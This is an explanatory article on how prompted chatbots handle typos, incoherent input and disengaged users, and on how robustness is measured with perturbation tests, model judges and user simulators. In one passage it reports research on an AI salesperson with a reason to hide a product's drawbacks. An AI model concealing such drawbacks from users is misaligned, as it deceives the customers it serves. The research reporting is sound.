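# How well prompted chatbots handle typos, incoherent messages and disengaged users

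## Prompted chatbots and the kinds of input that trouble them

A prompted chatbot is a general language model that a developer has turned into a chatbot for one task using only written instructions. (A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues.) The instructions, called the system prompt, come before the conversation, and the user normally does not see them. They might tell the model to take restaurant bookings or to collect a patient's symptoms before an appointment. Much of the appeal is that the developer does not have to gather example conversations or train a model for the task.

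People using prompted chatbots make typos, type in all capitals, change their minds halfway, answer in one word, wander off the subject, or send messages that make no sense. Whether the chatbot stays coherent and on task depends partly on the model and partly on how the software feeds it the conversation, a procedure that is simpler than most users would guess.

### How a reply comes about

Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers who run open models, describes a chat model as a program that continues a sequence of text fragments, like any other language model. The conversation is a way of arranging that sequence. For a restaurant-booking chatbot, one exchange goes like this:

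1. The developer writes the system prompt: find out the part of town, the cuisine, the day and the number of people, then confirm the booking.
2. The user sends a message. The software joins the system prompt, every earlier message and reply, and the new message into one long text, with special markers to show who is speaking where.
3. The software adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, some models carry on writing the user's message instead of answering it.
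4. The model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment, the software picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an end marker. (Reasoning models first generate a stretch of working that the user does not see.)
5. The software shows the reply to the user and adds it to the text. The next message starts again from step 2.

The model keeps nothing between replies, so its only record of its earlier replies is the transcript it receives. In *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers to send the full history with every request. It adds that developers can write the assistant's earlier turns themselves instead of using Claude's replies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, likewise describes each request as independent.

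Both companies also offer to store the history on their own servers, but the earlier turns still go into the model, and OpenAI still bills all of them as input. Compaction, however, changes what the model receives. Once a conversation passes a set length, software can replace earlier turns with a condensed version. OpenAI encrypts its version and does not intend for humans to read it, so a developer cannot easily check whether it still includes a stray remark from early in the conversation.

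An odd message can keep affecting a chatbot's replies after the chatbot has responded to it. Suppose the booking chatbot asks what part of town the user wants, the user types "W", and the chatbot answers that Wednesday is fine and asks about the part of town again. The transcript now contains an ambiguous letter and the chatbot's confident statement about Wednesday, and every later reply depends on both. If the user is not paying attention, the confirmation will list Wednesday too. Similarly, a chatbot can become more likely to repeat a stock reply that already appears several times in the transcript.

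The same mechanism also lets the user correct mistakes. If the user writes "no, west side", that correction is added to the text next to the mistake, and the model can use all of it. The model may or may not follow the correction, and experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on chosen examples. Prompting changes only the text that the model continues.

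Nearly every prompted chatbot uses a model that somebody has already fine-tuned, so the distinction between prompted and fine-tuned chatbots is less clear than it sounds. As Hugging Face explains, training usually begins with a huge corpus of text, which produces a base model. The maker then often fine-tunes the base model on data in the form of messages, so that it answers instead of continuing the text. A prompted chatbot has had no further training for its particular task and users. How well it copes with typos or disengaged teenagers therefore depends on what the maker's general training happened to cover and what the prompt says.

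This general training can leave a model dependent on small details of format. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are chat models built on the same base, Mistral-7B, but they use different markers for the user's turn. Hugging Face warns that the wrong markers make performance drastically worse, even though the words of the message stay the same. This is a problem for developers, since users never type the markers.

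A developer who wants the booking chatbot to handle unclear answers can write "if the answer is unclear, ask again" in the system prompt. On recent Claude models, the developer can also add a system message partway through the conversation, with the same authority as the original. Alternatively, the developer can collect conversations in which unclear answers receive good replies and fine-tune the model on them. An instruction takes minutes to change, but it works only to the extent that the model already follows such instructions. Fine-tuning requires data and effort, and the result applies only to the model that was tuned.

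### Tokens, and what a typo does to them

A model continues a sequence of text fragments called tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about four characters, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens before the model processes it. The splits depend on spelling, capitalization and the space before a word.

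Here is one message typed twice. The split is illustrative, and real tokenizers would each cut it somewhat differently.

| Message | Pieces | Count |
|---|---|---|
| I need to see a doctor tomorrow | I · need · to · see · a · doctor · tomorrow | 7 |
| I NEDE TO SEE A DOCTRO TOMOROW | I · N · EDE · TO · SEE · A · DO · CT · RO · TOM · OR · OW | 12 |

A person reads both lines as the same request, but the model receives two quite different sequences of tokens. In the lower one, the common token "doctor" is replaced by three fragments that appeared mostly in other contexts in the model's training data.

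Capital letters and typos can make a tokenizer split a word into more tokens. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, found that "running" was a single token in every tokenizer they compared, while "RUNNING" became two or more tokens in most of them and stayed whole in the tokenizer of Google's Gemma-2. Capitalizing entire test passages raised the token count by 7.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of "young", which is one token, and the typo "youneg", which is split into "you" and "neg".

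Some designs reduce the effect. *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (2026) describes recording capitals as a separate code, so that "ash", "Ash" and "ASH" can all share one vocabulary entry. Typos are harder to handle. Keeping whole words together can help a tokenizer on clean text, but in the tests of *TokSuite* (2025), tokenizers that did this tended to suffer more from noise, because one wrong character breaks up a previously intact word. Tokenizers that already use smaller pieces split the misspelled word much as they split the correct one.

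Splitting a word into more pieces does not necessarily make the answer worse. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) offers some evidence that it can, with a few examples in which replacing a word that fragments with a synonym that stays whole led to a better result. But in *Broken Tokens?* (2025), Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct proved robust when forced to read Chinese text one character at a time. Every character in that experiment was correct and only the splits were unusual, whereas a typo changes both the characters and the splits. Without a control, it is hard to tell which change did the harm. The typo study provided one by comparing misspelled words with correctly spelled words split into the same number of pieces ("you" and "neg" against "y" and "oung").

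Capitals also complicate matters because they carry information. Dillitzer and colleagues found that models which answer directly, without a reasoning stage, give more weight to a capitalized word in lower-case text, even when the word's tokens stayed stable. That seems reasonable, since the capitals in "I am NOT allergic to nuts" are there for emphasis and are not noise.

### Four kinds of troublesome input

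Troublesome inputs fall roughly into four kinds. Surface noise changes the form of a message but leaves its meaning recoverable. Incoherent or off-topic content is legible but does not serve the conversation. Disengagement is a lack of effort, as when a user gives evasive or one-word replies or leaves. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to build or test a system and those it later receives.

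The table gives an example of each kind of input, in reply to the booking chatbot's question about the part of town. It also gives the nearest category in the most useful existing taxonomy, from *Sources of Noise in Dialogue and How to Deal with Them* (Chen and Yu, 2022).

| Kind | Example | Nearest category in Chen and Yu |
|---|---|---|
| Surface noise | "teh WSET side plz" | Text perturbations |
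| Incoherent or off-topic content | "The Northern Lights are beautiful this time of year." | Beyond ordinary noise; milder cases count as non sequiturs |
| Disengagement | "idk", then "whatever", then silence | None |
| Distribution shift | Office staff tested the chatbot in full sentences; its users dictate in a second language | Out-of-distribution input |

Unlike the other kinds of difficult input, distribution shift can occur even when every message looks normal. A whole population of users may write in a way that they all understand but that the developer never tested.

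Chen and Yu derived their taxonomy from conversations sampled from ten dialogue datasets, at least 100 from each. Five expert annotators reviewed every conversation twice, and the taxonomy leaves out any source of noise that appeared less than 0.1% of the time. Its main division is between training noise and inference noise. Training noise is in the data that developers use to build a system: wrong labels, inconsistent date formats, and rude or unnatural example conversations. The developer of a prompted chatbot has no such dataset, so this category mostly does not apply.

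Inference noise arises when people use the finished system, and Chen and Yu divide it by whether the system should have been able to cope. Out-of-distribution input lies outside what the developers prepared the system for, as when a customer asks a flight-booking agent about frequent flyer miles, wants to fly to "Puffville", a place new to the system, or needs a taxi instead of a flight. A dialogue breakdown occurs when the request is within the system's scope but the message is unclear. The message may be ambiguous ("Yea, let's go with that one"), or so short, wordy or irrelevant that the request gets lost. Breakdowns also include text perturbations, which cover typos, the hesitations and restarts of speech, and speech-recognition errors such as transcribing "recognize speech" as "wreck a nice beach".

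The "distribution" is harder to define for a prompted chatbot. Chen and Yu could identify what was missing from a training set. A general model's training data includes some of nearly everything, and the developer usually does not know how much. In practice, the reference point becomes the conversations the developer used to test the prompt.

About 11% of the conversations in the sample contained at least one instance of noise. This is not an estimate of how often the public sends messy messages, because it includes annotators' labelling mistakes and comes from curated datasets. Paid workers playing customers wrote many of these datasets, though one contains recordings of real Alexa users.

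Chen and Yu also measured the damage by training GPT-2 medium, a small model by present standards at 345 million parameters, on clean data and then on data with 10% corruption, and comparing the scores. Out-of-distribution input, which they created by withholding whole subject areas from training, lowered performance by 16.3% on average. Dialogue breakdowns, which they imitated by rewording utterances, lowered it by about 5.5%. Out-of-distribution input plausibly does more harm than breakdowns in later systems too, but the size of the drops may not apply to them, because GPT-2 medium learned each task from one dataset.

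### Where noise ends and meaning begins

Under Chen and Yu's rule for their paraphrasing category, true noise changes the text but not what the user intends. If the intention has changed, they treat the message as adversarial behaviour that goes beyond ordinary dialogue noise. Their example is the remark about the Northern Lights.

The rule is sensible, but some of Chen and Yu's own cases don't fit it neatly. Asked about the part of town, one user replies "I would like Italian food." Chen and Yu classify this as noise, as a non sequitur, because it doesn't answer the question. But the reply is true and useful, so the chatbot should note the cuisine and ask about the area again. Filtering the message out would lose a quarter of the information needed for the booking. "Adversarial" is also a strong word for someone who mentions the Northern Lights, since that person may be lonely, distracted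 or typing into the wrong window.

Typos can also be hard to tell from intended wording. "I can now come on Friday" may be a slip for "I can not come on Friday", and both sentences are grammatical. "Puffville" could be a real town or a misspelling of one. The disfluency in "Thursday, no, Friday" is also a correction, and a chatbot that discards it books the wrong day. These cases matter for measurement because tests that compare a clean message with an altered copy assume that the two mean the same thing.

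The taxonomy omits disengagement for a related reason. It classifies messages, and disengagement is a state of the user. Chen and Yu give the one-letter reply "W", for "west", as an example of an over-simplified request, but it could come from a user who has stopped caring or from a cooperative user in a hurry. The rest of the conversation is the only way to tell which, and sometimes even that is not enough.

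### Noise in dialogue systems before large language models

None of these troubles is new. Earlier task-oriented systems worked within a fixed domain, typically as a pipeline. A language-understanding module turned each message into an intent, such as "request a start time", and a set of slots, such as the film title and the date. A dialogue manager tracked the slots and chose the next action, which a third module put into words. Each module relied on the output of the one before it, so an early misreading could carry through to the reply.

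Li, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-End Task-Completion Neural Dialogue Systems*, measured how errors in intents and slots affected a chatbot's success. Their system booked cinema tickets for a simulated user, and a conversation succeeded only if it ended with a booking that met all the user's wishes. The researchers randomly corrupted intents and slots at a chosen rate. They then compared an agent that followed hand-written rules with one trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward over many practice conversations.

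| Error rate | Rule-based agent | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 90% |
| 0.10 | 21% | 79% |
| 0.20 | 12% | 76% |

The rule-based agent lost about 70% of its successes and the trained agent about a sixth. Li and colleagues injected the errors after the step that interprets the user's message, so the experiment shows what happens once a system has misread a message, but not how often typos cause misreadings. The rule-based agent was also poor even without errors. In one sample conversation with no misreadings, it worked through its list of questions and booked the tickets without telling the user the start time or the theatre, both of which the user had asked for.

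Wrong slot values did more damage than missing slots or wrong intents. An agent can ask for a missing film title, but if the title is wrong, nothing indicates the error and the agent books the wrong film. Where the trained agent still performed well, it had learned to double-check with the user, which made conversations slightly longer.

Training was not a general solution because it needed large datasets. In *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems*, Shalyminov (2020) describes deep-learning systems trained on small datasets as severely lacking robustness to disfluencies and to requests outside their domain. Large datasets were expensive and often needed expert annotation, and each new domain required another.

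A prompted chatbot needs no fixed list of intents and slots, and no separate dataset for each domain. It can take "teh WSET side plz" as written. But a confident misreading is as dangerous as it was for the ticket agent, and harder to spot from outside. The old pipeline stored its mistake in a named slot that a developer could inspect, whereas the chatbot's mistake may appear only as a phrase in the transcript, or not at all until the booking turns out wrong.

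## How robustness is measured

A developer can test whether the booking chatbot copes with messages like "teh WSET side plz" in three ways. The cheapest is to send the same request with and without the typos and compare the results. The developer can also have a program play the customer through a whole conversation, or recruit people to do it. These methods do not always give the same result, and a chatbot can look much better with a simulated customer than with a human one.

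### Perturbation tests

A perturbation test compares a system's output on a clean input with its output on an altered copy that has the same meaning. The researcher adds one kind of noise, such as swapped letters or capitals, to a set of test messages, runs both versions through the same model and scores the results. Only the noise differs, so this design is the best at showing that noise caused a change.

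Suppose the booking chatbot goes through 100 test conversations, once with clean messages and once with typos. With clean messages, 80 end in the right booking. With typos, 14 of those 80 fail, while 6 of the 20 earlier failures now succeed.

| | Succeeds with typos | Fails with typos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds when clean | 66 | 14 | 80 |
| Fails when clean | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

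Suppose a chatbot completes 80 of 100 tasks when messages are clean and 72 when they are noisy. The absolute drop is the clean score minus the noisy score, or 80 − 72 = 8 percentage points. The relative drop divides that by the clean score, giving 8 / 80 = 10%. Answer flips are outcomes that change in either direction. If 14 tasks go from success to failure and 6 go from failure to success, there are 14 + 6 = 20 flips.

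Although the drop was only 8 points, the outcome changed for one customer in five. The relative drop is most useful for comparing systems that start from different levels, as Li and colleagues' two ticket agents did.

Typos don't necessarily cause every flip, though. A language model picks its words partly at random, so some outcomes would change even if the researcher ran the clean messages twice. If 15 outcomes in 100 differ between two clean runs, most of the 20 flips may have nothing to do with typos. The drop could also be due to chance. If typos made no difference and each flip was equally likely to go either way, a split at least as lopsided as 14 to 6 would still occur about 12% of the time. A careful researcher therefore repeats the clean condition and uses far more than 100 conversations.

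A typo that changes the meaning, such as "now" for "not", invalidates the comparison between clean and noisy messages. Noise generated by a program may also differ from human mistakes in kind or number. In conversation, a fixed script soon stops working. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) points out that a stored reply such as "yes" or "that one" can become incoherent when the chatbot asks a different question from the one in the original conversation. Perturbation tests therefore suit single messages best. Testing a whole conversation requires a user who can respond, and then the clean and noisy versions come to differ for reasons other than the noise.

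### Aptitude and unreliability

Repeated runs also make it possible to separate what a model can do from how dependably it does it. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, run the same task N times, score each run from 0 to 100, and calculate three figures from the scores S₁ to S_N:

- Average performance = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N
- Aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores
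- Unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Here are two invented sets of eleven runs on one booking task. Each run's score is the share of details the chatbot got right. By the usual method, the 10th percentile of eleven scores is the second-lowest and the 90th percentile is the second-highest.

| Messages | Scores in order | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80, 80, 80, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 100, 100, 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 − 80 = 20 |
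| Noisy | 20, 30, 50, 60, 70, 80, 80, 90, 90, 100, 100 | 70 | 100 | 100 − 30 = 70 |

The average falls by 20 points even though the best runs are as good as before. A developer who tried the noisy messages once or twice could easily see a perfect booking and stop testing.

Laban and Hayashi calculate the figures for each task and then average them across the test set. In their example, a model's average falls from 90% to 60%. The model might always succeed on six tasks out of ten and always fail on the other four, which gives an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. Or it might succeed in six or seven runs out of ten on nine of the tasks, which gives an aptitude of 90 and an unreliability of 90. Starting again would help a user in the second case but not in the first.

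Percentiles can hide large differences in success rate when a run can only pass or fail. If a chatbot passes one task in two of ten runs and another task in eight of ten, both tasks have an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, and only their average scores differ.

### Scoring coherence and staying on task

All these figures depend on someone being able to tell a good conversation from a bad one. Human coders can notice that a chatbot has contradicted itself or dropped the subject, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, had five people mark ten kinds of awkward behaviour in 1,080 turns of human and simulated conversation. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, where 1 means that coders rank the conversations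 identically and 0 means no relation. Agreement was 0.73 for interruptions, 0.42 for going off topic, 0.21 for unclear intent and almost zero for misunderstandings. Misunderstandings were rare, so that last figure is unreliable. Agreement was also only 0.52 when the coders scored whole conversations out of 10 for consistency.

Checking a database's final state avoids these disagreements by ignoring almost all of the conversation. The best-known example is τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks for a customer-service agent. The agent is a prompted chatbot with tools for looking up and changing records, and its instructions include the company's policies. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lost in Simulation* that the agent succeeds only if it leaves the database exactly as the answer key requires and its messages contain the information the customer asked for.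 Software checks the second condition by looking for matching text.

Such a database check is consistent, but its result can differ from the user's judgment. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, asked people who had just used a τ-bench agent whether it had completed their task. They rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The users were probably wrong in some of these cases, since an agent that confidently confirms the wrong change looks successful to someone who doesn't know the correct answer. But the check can also reject a valid alternative solution, and it gives the same score to a completed task and a correct refusal. It also measures almost nothing about coherence, since people's ratings of efficiency and smoothness were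 nearly the same for conversations that passed and those that failed.

The cheapest way to score coherence is to have another language model grade the transcript, but model judges tend to favour fluent, agreeable text. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than users did on a three-option scale, which is more than half the scale's width, but rated its task completion slightly lower than users did. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a model judge gave simulated users a higher quality score than the users in reference dialogues, 0.851 against 0.772, partly because its scoring guide rewarded long conversations with many follow-ups.

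Scores also depend on which model is the judge. In *MIRRORBENCH*, Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play both sides of a set of conversations and had several models rate how closely the simulated users resembled real ones. The ratings ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the experiment by Kamoi and colleagues, the judge (o4-mini) found unclear intent in 42 turns, compared with about 10 on average for the human coders, and 12 interruptions, compared with the coders' 33. Judges can still help show which conversations are better. Hathidara and colleagues report correlations of 0.61 to 0.70 between one judge's similarity scores and those of human experts, which is respectable given how much human coders differ. An absolute score from a single judge is much less trustworthy than a comparison between two systems under the same judge.

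### How a user simulator works

A user simulator is a program, now usually a language model, that plays the user in a test conversation. It has its own prompt, which the chatbot never sees. For the booking chatbot, the prompt might describe a customer who wants an Italian meal for four on the west side on Friday but will accept Saturday. The software sends each of the chatbot's replies to the simulator, which uses its prompt and the transcript to generate the customer's next message. The software then sends that message to the chatbot. This continues until the simulator produces a stop signal or the conversation reaches a set length.

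Researchers can also control how the simulator gives out information. Laban and Hayashi cut each task into small pieces and instructed GPT-4o-mini to reveal at most one piece per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation. They inspected 200 conversations by hand and found that the simulator or the scoring software made an error in fewer than 5% of them. The error counted against the chatbot under test in fewer than 2% of the conversations.

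That inspection shows that the simulator followed its instructions, not that people talk that way. Laban and Hayashi acknowledge that their simulated user always states the overall aim at the start, supplies everything the chatbot needs by the end, and never gives up in frustration.

Giving a user simulator a goal can make the simulated user more coherent than the real one. Hathidara and colleagues had a model summarize what the user in each real conversation wanted and how the user behaved, and gave the summary to the simulator. Without a description like this, the simulators produced generic talk that judges immediately recognized as artificial. But Hathidara and colleagues acknowledge that a summary may smooth over odd or incoherent behaviour. If a real user wandered off the subject halfway through, the summary may include a purpose that the user never had.

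### Simulators compared with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues made the largest direct comparison of simulated and human users on τ-bench. They replaced the benchmark's simulator with 451 crowd workers, who role-played the customers in all 165 tasks, three to a task. They also ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so differences in the results came from the users.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode". Four smaller models that their makers had fine-tuned to imitate users or human-like behaviour gave success rates below the human figure, probably because they followed the role-play instructions poorly rather than because they were realistic. Some opened the conversation by introducing themselves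 as customer service.

The simulators were easier to serve, perhaps because they wrote fuller and more polite messages than the human participants did. In the transcripts, 29.0% of human messages were three words or shorter, against 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Politeness markers such as "please" and "thanks" appeared in 15.3% of human messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's. In a task about returning an air purifier, the human participant answered a request for a name and postcode with only the name and five digits, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, explained that it did not remember the order number, and finished in three turns. When the agent made a mistake in another task, the human customer repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologized and suggested something else.

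Zhou and colleagues summarized such differences in an index from 0 to 100, which averages six scores. Four cover behaviour (style, information, clarification and reactions to errors), one measures how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match those with people, and one measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. The score for each behaviour is twice the smaller of the simulator's and people's rates, divided by the sum of the two, times 100. For short messages, GPT-4o gets 2 × 1.0 / (1.0 + 29.0) × 100, or about 7. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike, and GPT-5 scored almost the same as the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

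Asking for realism did not fix the problem. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed too much uncertainty and showed no more emotion than before. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They describe this as a small first attempt, and a better prompt may exist.

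*Lost in Simulation* asked how much the choice of simulator matters and whether simulators represent some people better than others. On τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent, Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer:

| Simulated customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

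This gap of nearly 9 points arose without any change to the agent, and it is as large as many of the differences developers use to choose between agents.

Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups. Each participant completed four tasks from a set of 18, which the researchers had chosen to cover six levels of difficulty, defined by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. Across the 18 tasks, the agent's success rate was similar with the simulator (50.0%) and with Americans (45.2%), partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On tasks where the agent had failed every time with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans, and on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of the simulated runs, it succeeded 39.0% of the time. The average gap across the difficulty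 levels was 15.1 percentage points.

Some of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the tasks were sorted. A task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks in the 0% group presumably had a true success rate above zero. This does not explain the shortfall at the 60% level, and the exact figures are uncertain because each level has only three tasks.

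In the US, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. The simulator also matched the Black speakers less closely, with an average gap of 20.3 points, against 11.7 for the White speakers. The study cannot separate the effects of dialect and race because it recruited only those two combinations. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

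Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to decide who was at fault. With simulated customers, the agent alone caused 48.9% of the failures and the user 40.0%. With people, the agent caused 24.5% and the user 62.2%, through misunderstandings, ambiguous messages and requests they only partly carried out. A simulator that follows its instructions precisely leaves out the kind of failure that was most common with people.

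Kamoi and colleagues tried to measure how uncooperative people are with one another. Their framework, CoCoEval, takes 300 extracts from real meetings and debates and has a model continue each one for 30 turns, playing all the speakers. A model judge scores the human and simulated continuations and counts ten behaviours, including repetition, evasive answers and going off topic. The human conversations scored 5.2 out of 10 for consistency and 5.7 for collaboration. With ordinary prompts, conversations simulated by GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 scored between 8.2 and 9.9. The researchers had removed hesitations and fillers from some of the human transcripts, so the human baseline was already cleaner than real speech.

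When Kamoi and colleagues listed the ten behaviours in the prompt and asked for them as often as people show them, GPT-4.1 produced too many. Writing one turn at a time, it scored 1.3 on both scales. After fine-tuning on human conversations, it scored 5.3 and 5.7, almost exactly the human scores, but the mix of behaviours was wrong. The simulated speakers repeated themselves and kept agreeing ("That's right", "Alright", "Okay"). A simulator can evidently match people on an overall score without behaving like them. However, these were conversations among several people at work, and customers may treat a chatbot differently.

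In the comparisons on τ-bench, the customer and the agent broadly want the same thing. Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, studied cases where the user's and the AI's goals differ, such as a salary negotiation with an AI hiring manager or a conversation with an AI salesperson that has a reason to hide a product's drawbacks. They ran 2,000 simulations with GPT-4o on both sides, then had 290 people play the user. They varied the AI's characteristics, including its warmth and whether it sometimes showed its private reasoning. In the simulations, they also varied the user's extraversion and agreeableness.

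In the simulated negotiations, the user's personality influenced the results most. In the human study, the AI's characteristics mattered more, especially whether it displayed its reasoning. In the sales scenario, displaying the reasoning lowered a model judge's rating of the AI's truthfulness in simulation but raised it in the human study. The human participants themselves, however, found the AI less truthful when they could see its reasoning. The evidence that personality matters less with real people is weaker than it appears, because only 25 of the 290 participants scored low on agreeableness, which made an effect harder to detect. The method also gives no significance tests for individual effects.

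Measures of a simulator's realism also need testing. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged a simulator in ten ways, such as making it approve broken work, stop too early, pursue the wrong goal or favour one agent. They then checked whether existing measures gave the damaged versions lower scores. Two sets of measures detected six of the ten faults, another detected five, and the set adapted from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* detected none. A measure of average behaviour can easily miss a simulated user who talks normally about the wrong thing. The paper's new measures detected all ten, though the same researchers designed both the faults and the measures. These results are a reason to be wary of the 76.0 on the earlier index, but they don't affect the finding that the agent succeeded less often with people, because that rests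 on a direct comparison.

### The case for simulators

Most researchers who have documented these faults still use simulators, with good reason. Laban and Hayashi ran more than 200,000 conversations for an estimated $5,000, or about two and a half cents each. A simulator can also repeat the same conversation ten times, which a person cannot, and researchers need that repetition to calculate unreliability. Human trials are too slow for a developer who has changed one line of a prompt and wants to know by the afternoon whether anything broke.

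Zhou, Sun and colleagues accept that simulators are still useful for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons of models. They recommend comparing agents widely in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to check whether the ranking holds. This check is necessary because changing the simulator can change the ranking, as *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) notes. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) proposes a more practical test of a simulator, in which an assistant is trained with it and then evaluated with people.

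Laban and Hayashi add that a gentle simulator makes poor results more credible, because a chatbot that does badly with a patient simulated user who always supplies the missing facts will probably do at least as badly with the public. This holds for patience, but a simulator can also be unnatural in ways that make a task harder, such as giving out facts one at a time. The agent in *Lost in Simulation* did better with people than with the simulator on the hardest tasks. Good results are less trustworthy, since success with a compliant user is weak evidence of success with a difficult one. Some researchers now build deliberately difficult simulators. According to *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026), earlier work found that fine-tuning a simulator for realism significantly lowered agents' measured performance.

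### Who takes part in trials with people

Trials with real people are the only direct evidence of how people behave, but they allow somewhat less control. Nobody can hold the same conversation twice, once with typos and once without, so a trial has to compare groups or tasks. Participants are also usually playing a part, so a crowd worker given a script about a faulty air purifier has less reason than a real customer to get angry or insist on a refund.

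Many trials also screen out careless or error-prone participants. Cohen and colleagues accepted only people who had completed at least 100 online tasks with a 99% approval rate. Participants in *Lost in Simulation* had to download a log of each conversation and upload it to a form, which many inattentive people would fail to do.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues kept only conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had followed the task with reasonable effort, stayed in character and answered the survey thoughtfully. GPT-5 rejected 15 of the 51 conversations that one of the researchers had also graded by hand, including 6 that the researcher had passed. The filter is meant to remove people who click through for the money, from whom researchers learn little about an agent. It may also remove participants who give one-word answers or ignore the question, because they can look the same,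 and real customers do both. The 63.6% success rate with people therefore applies to fairly diligent participants, and the rate for an unfiltered public could well be lower.

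## The view that a capable model with a clear prompt is robust enough

One view is that a capable model with clear instructions already copes with messy users well enough for most applications. The argument starts from the training text, which includes forum posts, product reviews and angry complaints as well as books and encyclopedias. Misspellings like "tomorow" appear in it many times, usually among words that make the meaning plain. Rambling messages, one-word answers and stretches of capitals are also common. A model that has learned to predict how such text continues has, in effect, had a lot of practice at working out what careless writers mean.

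The other half of the argument is that a prompt ties the model less closely to one kind of input than fine-tuning does. A model fine-tuned on a few thousand tidy booking conversations may pick up their accidental features, such as requests always being full sentences. The instruction "find out the part of town, the cuisine, the day and the number of people" sets a goal but leaves open how users spell, how much they write and what mood they are in. Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* that prompting should suffer less from unfamiliar input than fine-tuning does, because it leaves the model's original weights unchanged.

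This view allows that prompted chatbots sometimes fail, as long as the failures are rare or a change to the prompt would fix them. A more serious difficulty is that a model may recognize a messy message and still answer it badly. On a forum, a rambling post may draw a helpful reply, a joke, an insult or more rambling, and the training text contains all four. *Exploring The Design of Prompts For Applying GPT-3 based Chatbots* (Kumar, Musabirov and colleagues, 2022) mentions OpenAI's advice to developers at the time to give a chatbot an identity, because without one it might start to mimic the user or become sarcastic. The view therefore assumes both that the training text enables the model to understand messy messages and that the prompt leads it to reply helpfully.

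### GPT-3 against fine-tuned models

Si and colleagues reported early results that favoured prompting. They used code-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and put 8 or 16 worked examples of each task in its prompt. They compared it with BERT and RoBERTa, much smaller models fine-tuned on the datasets that the examples came from. They tested both kinds of model on questions that differed from those datasets in one of three ways.

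Under domain shift, the questions are about passages from new sources. For the AdvGLUE test, programs search for small changes to the text that fool a model, and people filter the results. A spurious correlation is a shortcut that works in the training data but fails elsewhere. For example, two questions that share most of their words usually mean the same thing, but "Did the dog bite the man?" and "Did the man bite the dog?" do not.

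Each cell shows the score on familiar data, followed by the score on the changed data. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except in the first row, where partly correct answers earn some credit.

| Change | Test | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Prompted GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain shift | MRQA | 81.6 → 62.1 | 79.8 → 77.2 |
| Perturbation | AdvGLUE | 91.7 → 51.7 | 84.2 → 69.3 |
| Small edits that change the right answer | Contrast Sets | 86.1 → 71.1 | 85.5 → 80.0 |
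| Spurious correlation | HANS | 89.1 → 77.1 | 77.6 → 75.3 |
| Spurious correlation | PAWS | 89.0 → 39.5 | 83.5 → 73.7 |

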